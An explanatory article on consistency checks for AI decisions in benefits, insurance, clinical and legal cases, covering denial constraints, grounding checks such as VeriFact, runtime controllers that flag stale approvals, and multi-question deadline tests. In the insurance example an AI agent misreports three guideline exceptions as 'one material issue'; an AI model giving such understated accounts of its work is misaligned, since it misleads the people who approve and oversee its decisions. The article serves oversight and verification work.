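# Checking AI decisions for contradictions with case records and earlier outputs

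## What a consistency constraint is

A consistency constraint is a rule about which combinations of recorded facts and outputs cannot all be right. The facts come from a case record, which contains the stored facts, documents and past decisions about one person or matter. An output is anything the AI system states about the case, such as a decision, a score, an extracted fact or a reason. These rules are useful for decisions about benefits, credit, insurance claims and legal cases, because the correct answer (the ground truth) is often unknown on the day of the decision and sometimes stays unknown. If a court jails a defendant, nobody can later check a prediction that he would have reoffended, as Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. A constraint can still expose a mistake in such a case, because at least one of two contradictory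 statements must be false.

In an invented benefits case, a household of three qualifies for a monthly payment if it is resident and its income is at most 2,100. Its record lists it as resident, with an income of 1,900. An AI model reads the record and produces three outputs: the eligibility decision "eligible", a risk score of 0.82 (the model's estimate of the probability that the payment will prove wrong), and the instruction "pay automatically". A month earlier, when the recorded income was 2,300, the same model output "not eligible".

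The agency checks the case against three constraints.

| | Constraint | Forbidden combination | Values in this case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | "Eligible" requires residence and a recorded income of at most 2,100 | "Eligible" with non-residence, or with an income above 2,100 | Resident, 1,900 | Pass |
| C2 | Automatic payment requires a risk score below 0.70 | "Pay automatically" with a score of 0.70 or more | 0.82 | Fail |
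| C3 | A changed decision requires a changed fact or rule | A different decision on the same facts under the same rule | Income went from 2,300 to 1,900 | Pass |

A violation is a combination of facts and outputs that breaks a constraint. The violation of C2 involves the score and the payment instruction. Either the score is too high, or the file should have gone to a caseworker, or both. C2 doesn't test eligibility, so its failure is not evidence that the household fails to qualify.

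C1 can catch only wrongful approvals, because every combination it forbids includes the output "eligible". If the model had refused this household at an income of 1,900, C1 would not have flagged the refusal. To catch wrongful refusals, the agency would need another constraint, under which "not eligible" requires non-residence or an income above 2,100.

The third column of the table follows a notation from database research. Zhou, Han and Wan (2026), in *EviDC*, define a denial constraint as a set of predicates (conditions that are true or false of the data) that cannot all hold together:

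¬(P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ … ∧ Pₖ)

In this notation, C2 is ¬(action = automatic ∧ score ≥ 0.70), and C3 is ¬(decision changed ∧ facts unchanged ∧ rule unchanged). C1 needs two denial constraints, one for residence and one for income. To check a constraint, a program tests each predicate in turn, and the case passes that constraint if any predicate is false. The case here passes C3 because "facts unchanged" is false.

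### The general form

Fluri and his co-authors wanted to find mistakes in models whose answers people cannot mark, and their definition covers much more than benefits. Let x₁, x₂, … be inputs and y₁, y₂, … the correct answers to them, which may be unknown. A consistency rule has two parts, a relation P among the inputs and a relation Q among the answers, chosen so that whenever P holds among the inputs, Q must hold among the correct answers. A model f is consistent with respect to the rule if, for all inputs,

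P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

One example is a forecast for the 2026 football World Cup. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because a team can't win the tournament without doing so. Here P is the relation "the first event cannot happen without the second", and Q is "the first probability is no higher than the second".

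When P holds, a violation of Q proves that at least one output is wrong, because Q would hold if every output were correct. This reasoning doesn't use the value of any correct answer, so it works without an answer key, but it also doesn't show which output is wrong. With forecasts of 50% for the title and 40% for the group stage, the 50% may be too high, the 40% may be too low, or both may be off.

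One counterexample is enough to show that a model is inconsistent, but Fluri and colleagues note that proving a model consistent on all inputs is hard for most properties.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) restates the definition for forecasting as a relation among the questions that implies a relation among the forecasts. The paper makes the word "must" precise by requiring the relation among the answers to hold for every feasible way the questions could turn out, so a rule that merely happened to hold last year does not qualify.

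C3 fits this form. The inputs are the household's file this month and last month, P is "same facts, same rule", and Q is "same decision". The bail experiments that Fluri and colleagues ran take a similar form, where the relation between inputs is that one has a worse criminal record than the other.

### When the record or the rule may be wrong

The proof assumes that the input reports the facts correctly. This is a safe assumption in chess, one of the fields in which Fluri and colleagues tested their method, because a chess engine's input is the position on the board itself. It is much less safe in a benefits office, where the correct decision depends on what the household actually earns, and the 1,900 in its file is a figure that somebody entered and could be wrong.

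Suppose the model had output "eligible" while the recorded income was still 2,300. C1 would fail. The decision may be wrong, the recorded income may be wrong (perhaps because a clerk entered a one-off back payment as regular pay), or the limit of 2,100 in the checking program may be last year's. If a constraint relates m recorded facts to n outputs, a violation proves only that at least one of the m facts, the n outputs or the rule itself is wrong, so there are m + n + 1 possible errors rather than n.

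Database researchers met this problem long before language models. Beskales, Ilyas and colleagues (2012), in *On the Relative Trust between Inconsistent Data and Inaccurate Constraints*, work through a table of ten people under the rule that two entries with the same given name and surname must have the same income. Three pairs break it:

- Danielle Blake appears twice, with the same birth date and incomes of 120,000 and 100,000.
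- Hong Li appears twice, with birth dates more than six years apart and incomes of 90,000 and 84,000.
- Ning Wu appears twice, with birth dates five days apart and incomes of 90,000 and 95,000.

The table probably holds two people named Hong Li, which would make the rule a bad one, since names identify people less reliably in some populations than in others. If the rule also requires the same birth date, the Li and Wu conflicts disappear and only the Blake conflict is left, which looks like an error in the data. Ning Wu's five days could also be a typing error, but we can't tell from the table alone. Beskales and colleagues conclude that the right repair depends on how much one trusts the data relative to the rule, which is usually unclear in practice.

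The origin of a rule matters for that judgement. Zhou and colleagues study rules that a program has mined from existing data. In their employee table, one such rule is that no two employees share an ID. When a new entry has an ID already in use, their algorithm drops the rule and looks for a weaker one that the enlarged table still satisfies. That makes sense if the rule was based only on the data. An income limit set by law is based on the law, so conflicting records can't refute it, however many there are. But the agency's copy of the limit can be wrong, as can its interpretation of what counts as income.

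### Hard constraints, soft constraints and tolerance

The constraints so far have all been hard constraints, which must hold because of logic, arithmetic or binding policy. A violation proves that there is an error in the facts, the outputs or the rule as written. A soft constraint usually holds, so a violation is a reason to investigate but not proof of an error.

The distinction between hard and soft constraints comes from official statistics, where offices check survey returns against rules called edits. Scholtus, in a 2013 article in Statistics Canada's journal, gives an example of each. The rule that profit must equal total turnover minus total costs is a hard edit, because it holds by definition. The rule that profit should be at most 60% of turnover is a soft edit, because a higher margin is implausible but occasionally real. A firm that reports turnover of 100, costs of 70 and profit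 of 40 has certainly made a mistake. If it instead reports costs of 30 and profit of 70, its arithmetic is right and it may just be very profitable. FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, makes the same distinction in its recommendations for statistical work, where a code missing from the official classification is an error, while a value that fails a soft edit deserves investigation and may turn out to be correct.

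Failing to distinguish hard edits from soft ones leads to mistakes. Scholtus describes how automatic editing programs treated every failed edit as an error in the data. Offices then had to either leave out soft edits, which let some errors through, or treat them as hard, which marked some correct values as wrong.

C1 is hard because it restates a condition of eligibility. C2 is also hard if the 0.70 limit is binding policy, and C3 is hard if the rule leaves no room for discretion. The agency could add a soft constraint that flags any household whose recorded income falls by more than 15% in a month. This would flag the invented household, whose income fell from 2,300 to 1,900, or about 17%. The flag would justify only a request for a payslip, since income can fall that much when someone loses shifts.

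Soft constraints on language models are easy to mistake for hard ones, because so many rules about text depend on two wordings having the same meaning. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) reports about 560,000 automated tests of such rules on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2, all now old models. A typical rule was that paraphrasing the input should leave the output unchanged. On average the models broke the rules in 18% of tests, and for one rule in up to 80%. The researchers examined 937 violations by hand and found that only around 62% were real faults. The rest were false alarms, in which the paraphrase had changed the meaning, the two outputs differed but were both acceptable, or the program that compared them made an error.

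Fluri and colleagues mostly use hard constraints for this reason. In their terms, this choice favours soundness (every reported violation is a real bug) over completeness (the checks find every bug). Looser constraints would flag more possible bugs, which people would then have to vet.

Tolerance is a separate setting: the size of disagreement that a constraint allows before it counts as a violation. Scores need one. Paleka and colleagues observe that an election model which outputs 48% on one run and 50% on the next is not thereby worthless. They therefore measure the size of an inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. For an event with probability p and its negation with probability q, which ought to sum to 1, the measure is

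V(p, q) = −2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

When q = 1 − p, the two square roots sum to 1 and V is 0. V is about 0.0001 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.51, and about 0.01 for 0.5 and 0.6. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed once V reaches about 0.01, which is roughly when a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 110%.

This measure distinguishes pairs that a plain difference would score the same. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 is also off by 0.1 in total, but its V is about 0.057, more than five times that of the earlier pair. The model gave the event a probability of 89% in one answer and implied 99% in the other, which correspond to odds of about 8 to 1 and 99 to 1.

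How many violations a check finds depends heavily on the tolerance chosen, so a violation rate means little without it. Fluri and colleagues gave Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman open-source chess engine, 200,000 positions along with rotated or mirrored versions that are equivalent under the rules. The engine scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions, by more than 0.25 in 0.6%, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

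C1 and C2 have no tolerance. An income of 2,101 fails, and so does a score of 0.70, because the agency needs a fixed cutoff. Comparing two runs of the risk model on the same file requires some tolerance, because a gap of 0.02 is probably noise. If the model gives 0.69 on one run and 0.71 on the next, the scores agree within that tolerance, but C2 still treats them differently.

### Format, accuracy and fairness

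A consistency check is easy to confuse with three other kinds of check.

*Format validity* concerns whether a value has the right type, structure or range. *Semantic Integrity Constraints* (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a date of birth that must have the form year-month-day, and puts most of the constraints that people place on language models in this class. A risk score of "high" or 1.4 would fail a format check. The score of 0.82 passes because it is a valid probability, but it still conflicts with the payment instruction.

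*Accuracy* is agreement with the ground truth. If one member of the household has an unreported second job and the true income is 2,250, then "eligible" is wrong, even though it agrees with the record and passes C1.

*Fairness* concerns how a system treats different people or groups. Every file could satisfy C1, C2 and C3 even if households from one district got higher risk scores on average, for no good reason, and caseworkers held up their payments twice as often. Fairness and consistency checks use overlapping techniques, because most fairness metrics, as Fluri and colleagues note, test whether predictions stay the same across individuals or populations, regardless of whether they are correct.

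### Where the idea comes from

The oldest ancestor of the consistency constraint is the program assertion, a statement about the values that a program's variables must have at a given point. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020), which adapted assertions to machine learning, traces them to Goldstine in 1947 and Turing in 1949. Turing compared using assertions to checking a long addition. Because of the carries, a checker who has only the final sum must check everything in one sitting. Column totals let the checker verify each column separately.

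The idea of rules that stored facts must satisfy together comes from databases. Lee and colleagues credit Codd's relational model of 1970 with the first description of these rules, called integrity constraints, which the early database systems INGRES and System R then implemented. A typical constraint in *HoloClean* (2017), a system for repairing data, is that no two entries may have the same postcode but different cities. Its rules can also include an "approximately equal" sign, which lets the constraint itself tolerate small differences.

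A software test normally needs an oracle, a way to tell whether the output is right, but many programs have none. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed running the program again on a related input and checking the relation between the results. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If it reports a distance of 34 from c to a on a large network, nobody can easily confirm that this is the shortest. But the distance from a to c must also be 34, and if b lies on the reported route, the distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to 34. In their example, these extra runs expose a fault in how the program updates its distances. The reverse-route check is valid only if every link runs both ways. On a map with one-way streets, the distances in the two directions can differ even when the program is correct.

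The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) defines such a rule as a relation among several inputs and their outputs. Fluri and colleagues describe their method as an instance of metamorphic testing. Chen and colleagues also repeated a caution from earlier work by Blum on programs that check other programs' outputs: an output the checker rejects is definitely incorrect, but one it accepts may be incorrect too.

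Lee and colleagues extend the database research to language models. Besides format rules, they define "grounding" constraints, which require that the source record support what a model extracts or summarises. In their example, a model extracts laboratory results from a patient's file, and the check is whether those exact words appear in the file.

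## Checking an output against the recorded facts of the case

The most direct consistency constraint compares one output with the case record. C1 in the benefits case does this, and a program can evaluate it easily because it involves only a decision and two fields, residence and income. An explanation in prose is harder to check. Suppose the model explains its decision on the invented household like this: "The household has three members and is resident. Its income is 1,900 a month, unchanged since last month, and it has no savings." Most but not all of this agrees with the file, so a single verdict on the whole explanation would be of little use to a caseworker.

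### The steps of a check

A checking program splits the output into claims. For each claim, it finds the relevant record entries, converts the claim and the entries to the same units, dates and identities, and applies the rule. It then reports a match, a contradiction or no evidence.

| Claim | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The household has three members | Three members | Match |
| It is resident | Resident | Match |
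| Its income is 1,900 a month | 1,900 this month | Match |
| Its income is unchanged since last month | 2,300 last month, 1,900 this month | Contradiction |
| It has no savings | No entry about savings | No evidence |

The decision "eligible" still passes C1, because last month's income has no bearing on it.

Splitting a text into claims can go wrong. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built a system that checks hospital summaries against patients' notes. When they split doctors' summaries into sentences, 19.8% of the results were instructions, questions or fragments too vague to be true or false. When they had a language model rewrite the summaries as "atomic claims", simple sentences that each state one relation between a subject and an object, the share fell to 0.4%. But the rewriting sometimes produced nonsense. One summary listed several tests, including a heart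 ultrasound, which together showed no heart or lung trouble and no infection around the eyes. The model extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot show.

Finding the right entry is easy when the record has an income field. When the evidence is somewhere in hundreds of pages of notes, the program has to search for it and may miss it.

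How weekly pay is converted to monthly pay can change the result of a check. Suppose a payslip shows 490 a week and the monthly limit is 2,100. Multiplying by four gives 1,960, which is under the limit. But a year has 52 weeks, so the monthly average is 490 × 52 / 12, or about 2,123, which is over it. The entry must also cover the same period and the same person or group as the claim. An income of 2,300 last month doesn't contradict a claim about this month's income, and one member's income of 1,400 doesn't contradict a household income of 1,900.

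Some comparisons require general knowledge as well as the record. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for checking claims such as "the patient took blood thinners within the past 12 hours". The system maps the medical terms to a standard vocabulary, and a language model writes a database query to test the claim. To confirm that a patient received a vasodilator (a drug that widens blood vessels), the query combines the patient's record, which lists the drug nitroprusside, with a separate table of medical knowledge, which lists nitroprusside as a vasodilator. If either entry is missing, the query finds no support for the claim even though it is true.

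### Why "no evidence" differs from "contradicted"

Let R be the statements in the record and K the definitions and general knowledge that the check uses, such as the number of weeks in a year. Assume that R and K don't contradict themselves or each other. For a claim c, the result is

- a match if R and K together imply c;
- a contradiction if R and K together imply that c is false;
- no evidence if they imply neither.

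A contradiction proves an error somewhere, as any violation of a hard constraint does, so the caseworker needs to find out which statement about last month's income is wrong. A result of "no evidence" doesn't prove an error, because the household may really have no savings. She needs a bank statement to check that claim.

An agency can still forbid unsupported claims by requiring a source in the file for every reason it gives. The savings claim would then break the rule even if it were true. The violation shows that the explanation lacks documentation, and the agency shouldn't treat it as proof that the household has hidden money.

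A missing entry can show that something did not happen if the record is complete for that kind of fact. If the agency's ledger lists every payment it makes, no entry for March means it paid nothing that month. Database researchers call this the closed-world assumption. It is reasonable for the agency's payments but not for a household's savings, which the agency may not know about.

Studies of medical text classify these errors differently, so their error rates are hard to compare. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, separates contradictions from unsupported assertions, which are facts that appear in the summary but not in the chart, and counts omissions as a third kind of error. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of ward-round records for poisoning patients, uses one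 category, "fabrications", for both content that contradicts the source and content that evaluators can't trace to it. A rise in fabrications could mean that a model contradicted the source more often, or only that it added more content the source doesn't mention.

### Semantic integrity constraints

An agency that runs thousands of cases through a model will want to state its rules once and apply them to every case. Lee and colleagues propose writing the rules into the database query that calls the model, as what they call semantic integrity constraints. These constraints test the language model's output while the query runs, whereas ordinary integrity constraints test stored data. The person writing the query states what must be true of the output, and the database system chooses how to test it.

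In their hospital example, the model extracts examination findings and medical history as well as laboratory results. It then summarises the history and selects the patients who are likely to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The steps need different constraints:

- *Grounding* (support in the source) needs only a search for the exact words when the model extracts a passage. A summary uses new words, so another model has to judge whether it agrees with the source.
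- *Relevance* requires that the output be what the query asked for. If the model copies a patient's social history word for word in place of the medical history, the passage passes the grounding check but fails this one.
- *Exclusion* keeps unwanted content out, such as test results in the summary of the medical history.
- *Soundness* concerns the reasoning behind an output. The sepsis step outputs only yes or no, so there is no text to look up in the record. The system therefore has the model list its premises and reasoning steps, and another model checks that the premises come from the input and that the steps are valid.

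A grounding constraint on the summary also applies automatically to the extracted history that the model wrote it from. Otherwise, the summary could agree with a history that the model had made up.

Lee and colleagues measure a check's reliability by its precision (the share of reported violations that are real) and its recall (the share of real violations that it reports). They give checks by fixed code 100% on both, and checks by a language model lower scores. The 100% applies only to the rule as written, so a laboratory result copied exactly from last year's notes passes an exact-words check even if the query needed this year's result.

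Constraints can also conflict. A user might ask for a list of a patient's conditions with full details, but also ask that it exclude anything that could identify the patient. If the details include diagnosis dates and doctors' names, no output can satisfy both constraints. Lee and colleagues propose analysing constraints for such conflicts and warning the user.

When an output fails, the system reruns the step up to a set number of times. If the output still fails, the system passes it on, drops it or stops the query, as the user chooses. The paper is a design proposal and reports no experiments. In its hardest case, one model judges whether another model's summary agrees with the record, which is the task Chung and colleagues tested.

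### How well a model can check text against a record

Chung and colleagues compared two accounts of the same hospital stay for each of 100 patients in MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified hospital records from Boston. A clinician had written one account for the discharge summary, and Llama 3.1 70B, now an old model, wrote the other from the patient's notes.

VeriFact splits an account into statements and searches the patient's notes for up to 50 relevant facts per statement. Llama 3.1 70B then labels the statement using only those facts. "Supported" means that the record fully supports it. "Not Supported" covers both contradiction and partial support, and "Not Addressed" means that the record doesn't mention it. Three clinicians labelled each statement from the full notes, and their majority vote became the reference answer. The first round of labelling took 25 clinicians a combined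 1,618 hours.

The preprint has 13,290 statements, while the final dataset, which Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, has 13,070. In the preprint, VeriFact matched the reference answer on at most 92.7% of statements. The version in the journal NEJM AI reports 93.2%, according to HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). Both versions compare this with the highest agreement between clinicians, which was 88.5%, and the preprint suggests that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task.

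That comparison favours VeriFact, because the two figures measure different things. In the preprint, the 92.7% is for whole sentences in the model-written accounts, while the 88.5% is for atomic claims:

| Statements from model-written accounts | VeriFact and the majority vote | Two clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Atomic claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

Agreeing with a majority is also easier than agreeing with one colleague. When three clinicians split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, but only one clinician disagrees with the majority. If we ignore the few statements on which all three differed, a clinician's rate of disagreement with the majority is half the rate between pairs. The average clinician would then match the majority on about 92% of sentences and 94% of atomic claims. By this estimate, VeriFact is about level with the clinicians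 on sentences and behind them on atomic claims. The estimate somewhat favors the clinicians, since each one's vote counted toward the majority. But VeriFact's figures are also favorable to it, because they are the best of 72 combinations of settings tried on the same patients.

Most statements in the model-written accounts had support in the notes, so overall agreement depends mainly on "Supported", the easiest label. Among atomic claims in these accounts that at least one of the three clinicians labelled "Not Supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. Agreement is lower here partly because this selection leaves out every claim that all three labelled "Supported". Still, 34% is about what we'd see if the clinicians split two to one on nearly all the remaining claims.

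VeriFact was poor at telling "Not Supported" from "Not Addressed". One of its best configurations never used "Not Addressed" for a sentence in a model-written account. An example in the paper shows the problem. The account describes a 77-year-old man with infected bile ducts, and VeriFact divided it into 30 claims, with these results:

- It labelled 27 claims "Supported".
- It labelled "Not Supported" the claim that doctors had intubated him because of worsening septic shock. The notes recorded that they had intubated him for a procedure, so the account had the event right and the reason wrong.
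- It also labelled "Not Supported" the claim that he had a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. VeriFact's explanation was that the retrieved notes didn't mention it. Under the paper's own definitions, that is a reason for "Not Addressed".
- It labelled "Not Addressed" the claim that he had been vomiting on arrival.

The accounts by clinicians show why an unsupported claim may be true. The clinicians had talked to patients and colleagues and read notes from other wards, and MIMIC-III contains neither those conversations nor those notes. VeriFact agreed with the reference answer less often on these accounts. Merging the two negative labels raised agreement by 10 to 15 percentage points, but only to about 79%.

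A "no evidence" result also depends on the search. In one configuration, retrieving 50 facts instead of 5 from the same record raised agreement on atomic claims in model-written accounts from 0.66 to 0.88, on a scale that corrects for chance. With only five facts, the model often lacked the evidence it needed.

Chung and colleagues list two limits that apply to any check of this kind. VeriFact assumes that the record is true, but records can contain errors. It also can't detect omissions, because it only tests statements that are in the text. To find omissions, a check has to start from the facts that should be in the text. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) uses key facts that clinicians define for each case. On these facts, a jury of language models agreed with the majority vote of seven physicians at a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 81%, against 67% for a single human expert.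 The reference for VeriFact was also a majority vote.

The VeriFact results also come from a narrow setting. All the generated summaries came from one language model and one writing procedure, according to CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare*, a news roundup that covers the journal version.

### Storing a model's summary as a claim

All these checks depend on keeping the model's own statements separate from the recorded facts. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a fictional insurance file, commercial-property submission 8871.

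A program reads the submission and records three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines. An AI agent then summarises them as "one material issue" and recommends binding (committing the insurer to the cover). A junior underwriter reads the summary and approves. The approval fails an authority check because the insurer's rules require a senior underwriter for a property worth 8.2 million dollars.

The summary fails a separate check against the record because it has no valid basis for reporting three exceptions as "one material issue". The two counts could be consistent if two of the exceptions were trivial or all three had the same cause. But the insurer's rules require staff to keep every materially relevant exception separate, and nobody with the authority to combine the exceptions recorded a decision to do so.

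This check is possible only because the three exceptions are still in the file. If the agent's summary had replaced them, a later check would compare "one material issue" with "one material issue" and report a match. Similarly, if the agency in the benefits case stored "income unchanged since last month" as a fact and dropped the 2,300, next month's check would find support for a false statement.

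Bhadane and colleagues prevent this by labelling each entry with its origin. A *fact* is an observation from an accountable source, an *assertion* is something the agent wrote, and a *signal* is an evaluator's judgement of the agent's work. An assertion can be recorded alongside the facts but can't change them. The labels don't guarantee that an entry is true. If the program that read the submission had missed an exception, the file would still list the other two as facts.

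Hospitals could have this problem with VeriFact, which treats everything in a patient's notes as fact. Chung and colleagues avoided circularity by removing the final discharge summary from the notes before the check. In regular use, a model-written summary would become part of the record, and VeriFact could then accept an error in the next summary because the earlier one contains the same error.

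A check against the facts also can't settle whether a supported assessment is a good one. If the agent had listed all three exceptions and still recommended binding, the summary would match the file, but an underwriter would still have to judge whether to insure the building.

### Stale decisions

A decision can match the record at first and stop matching it when the record changes. In another example from Bhadane and colleagues, an agent may approve insurance payouts below 5,000 dollars without senior review, and it approves a claim for 4,800. Before the insurer pays, a revised estimate raises the loss to 7,200, which requires senior review, so the approval is now a stale decision. A check against the original file would still pass, so the insurer has to check again, against the current file, just before it pays.

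This reverses C3 in the benefits case. C3 forbids a changed decision on unchanged facts. The constraint here forbids acting on an old decision after its facts have changed:

¬(a fact behind the decision changed ∧ nobody re-evaluated the decision ∧ the action went ahead)

The new decision may turn out to be the same as the old one, but someone has to make it.

To apply this constraint, the system must record which facts each decision used. In Bhadane and colleagues' design, a controller, the program that authorises the agent's actions, saves a *decision read set* with every decision. This lists every input the decision used, with its value and version. For the payout, the list includes the estimate of 4,800, the limit of 5,000, the version of the policy that sets the limit, and the agent's authority to approve. Every later event goes into a log whose entries nobody can alter or delete. When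 the 7,200 estimate arrives, the controller finds that the earlier decision used the old estimate, marks that decision as stale and evaluates the payment again. The new decision is to hold the payment and send the claim to a senior reviewer.

Suppose a decision made at position t in the log used the items k₁, …, kₙ. At a later position t′, the decision is current if and only if no event between t and t′ changed any of those items. A change counts even if it is later reversed, so if the estimate goes from 4,800 to 7,200 and back, the old approval remains stale. This is sensible because whoever gave the approval didn't know about the dispute over the estimate.

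The idea comes from databases. Under optimistic concurrency control, a method that Kung and Robinson published in 1981, a database checks before completing a transaction whether the data that the transaction read have since changed. Bhadane and colleagues apply the same test to business decisions, whose inputs, such as policies and earlier approvals, may change over days.

The insurer could also catch the 7,200 estimate with a simpler check, by comparing the amount with the limit just before paying, as Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge. The problem in submission 8871 is harder to catch. After the junior underwriter's mistake, a senior underwriter reviews all three exceptions, deals with the faulty summary and gives a valid approval. Before the insurer binds the cover, an inspection company reports a fourth exception. A check only for a senior underwriter's approval would pass the file, but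 the read set shows that the approval covered three exceptions and the file now has four.

The method works only if the read set is complete. Suppose the benefit limit of 2,100 applies only to households of three, and the read set lists the income and the limit but not the household's size. If one member moves out, the correct limit changes but no item in the read set does, so the old decision stays in force. Bhadane and colleagues recommend a wider read set or human review where the dependencies are unknown, although this leads to more interventions.

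An event can make a decision stale only once it has reached the log. The system also has to process the final check and the payment instruction as one uninterrupted step, so that no new estimate can arrive between them.

### The 42-case replay

Bhadane and colleagues tested their design on 42 cases, 27 with a failure and 15 without. Each case was a handwritten sequence of events with an expected outcome. Scripted proposals replaced a live agent, and no language model ran during the test. They compared their controller with a version that checked each proposed action only once.

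| Measure | Checked once | Rechecked after changes |
|---|---|---|
| Later-invalidated approvals identified, of 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Affected actions held before execution | 0 | 14 |
| Affected actions compensated afterwards | 0 | 1 |
| Actions that took effect although the final facts ruled them out, of 23 | 15 | 1 |
| Actions sent to a person, of 43 | 5 | 14 |
| Clean cases held unnecessarily, of 15 | 0 | 1 |

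In the compensated case, the relevant fact changed after a valid instruction was sent but before the outside system had finished carrying it out. A check before execution could not have stopped this action, so the controller could only arrange compensation.

The 15 to 0 result follows from how the authors set up the test. They wrote the policies, cases and expected outcomes, and the comparator never re-evaluates an approval, so it can't detect when one has become invalid. They acknowledge that a system that checked current policy just before execution could detect many of the same changes, but they didn't test one. Two of the four authors give email addresses at RunCtrl, which appears to be a company building this kind of control layer. The replay shows that the design does what its authors specified on cases they wrote, but it isn't evidence of how often stale approvals occur in real insurance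 work or how many the controller would catch.

The results on human review are more informative because they show a trade-off the authors had no reason to exaggerate. The controller sent almost three times as many actions to a person. That ratio wouldn't carry over to an ordinary office, since nearly two thirds of the scripted cases contained failures, but the office would also have to pay for repeat reviews.

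A separate comparison shows why the read set should leave out irrelevant facts. The authors wrote five more cases in which 10 to 20 irrelevant events followed an approval. A controller that treated every change to the file as relevant re-evaluated actions 74 times and cancelled five approvals unnecessarily. The controller that used the read set did neither. But the authors specified the relevant facts themselves, so the comparison doesn't test whether a program could identify them in a real file.

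Even a correct read set can cause unnecessary work. In the clean case that the controller held, the amount had changed but stayed within the same authority limit, so a fresh check gave the same answer. The insurer could avoid such holds by recording only that the amount was below 5,000. A change from 4,800 to 4,900 would then leave the approval in force, but the approval would cover an amount the approver had never seen.

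## Checking several outputs about one case against each other

A tester can't check an answer against the case record if the record doesn't cover that point, and often it doesn't, because the model's job is to work the point out. The tester can still ask the model several related questions about the case and compare the answers with each other.

Suppose the agency asks its model for the invented household's monthly income, how far that income is below the 2,100 limit, and whether the household is eligible. The model outputs 1,900, 300 and "eligible". At least one of the first two answers is wrong, whatever the household earns, because 2,100 − 1,900 is 200.

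This constraint relates outputs only to each other, so a wrong figure in the file doesn't explain the violation. A model that reads 1,900 and subtracts correctly will answer 200, even if the household really earns 2,250. The record can still cause a contradiction if it contains two incomes and the model uses a different one for each answer, but even then the answers can't all be right.

### Six questions about one filing deadline

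In *Time as Structure*, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) applied this method to deadlines for UK employment tribunal claims. Under the statutes they used, a worker has three months to claim, "beginning with" an event such as the dismissal. The day of the event counts, so the period ends three calendar months later, less one day. Contact with ACAS, the public conciliation service, pauses the time limit.

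The cases came from six judgments of the Employment Appeal Tribunal. The researchers tested one judgment under two statutes, which gave them seven rows of data. For each row they asked a model six questions.

In the invented answers below, the employer dismissed the worker on 10 March and the worker presented a claim on 12 June without contacting ACAS. The period for claiming ended on 9 June, so the claim was three days late.

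| Symbol | Question | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| p | On what date did the worker present the claim? | 12 June |
| d | What was the deadline? | 9 June |
| ℓ | What was the last date on which the claim could still have been in time? | 9 June |
| v | Was the claim in time or out of time? | Out of time |
| δ | How many days late was it? | 2 |
| c | Did the worker comply with the time limit? | No |

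Once p and d are fixed, the other four answers follow. Zhyrko and colleagues express this as four constraints:

| | In words | In symbols | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | The last permissible date is the deadline | ℓ = d | Pass |
| K2 | The days late are the presentation date minus the deadline | δ = p − d | Fail, since 2 ≠ 3 |
| K3 | The claim is in time exactly when it is zero or fewer days late | v = in time ⟺ δ ≤ 0 | Pass |
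| K5 | The worker complied exactly when the claim is in time | c = yes ⟺ v = in time | Pass |

A fifth relation is that the claim is in time exactly when p is no later than ℓ. It follows from K1, K2 and K3, so the researchers don't count it as a separate test.

From K2 alone, the mistake could be in p, d or δ. An answer of 2 would be right for a deadline of 10 June. The model may have subtracted the last day when asked for the deadline but not when asked for the delay, though the verdict is still correct.

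K5 repeats the question behind the verdict in different words. If a model breaks only K5, the wording of the question has probably affected its answer, and its arithmetic may be fine.

K1 holds by definition only if the model takes both questions to mean the same thing. Tribunals can accept some late claims, so a model that took ℓ to include a possible extension would break K1 without making a mistake.

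### Separate questions and one shared request

The researchers first asked each of the six questions in a separate call, so the model couldn't see its other answers. They then asked all six in one request.

| Model and method | Rows with six readable answers | Rows with a contradiction | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4, separate | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| gpt-5.4, one request | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
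| gemma4:e4b, separate | 5 of 7 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| gemma4:e4b, one request | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| llama3.1:8b, separate | 4 of 7 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 7 |
| llama3.1:8b, one request | 6 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The verdict column includes rows where the verdict was readable but another answer wasn't, so its totals can differ from those in the other columns.

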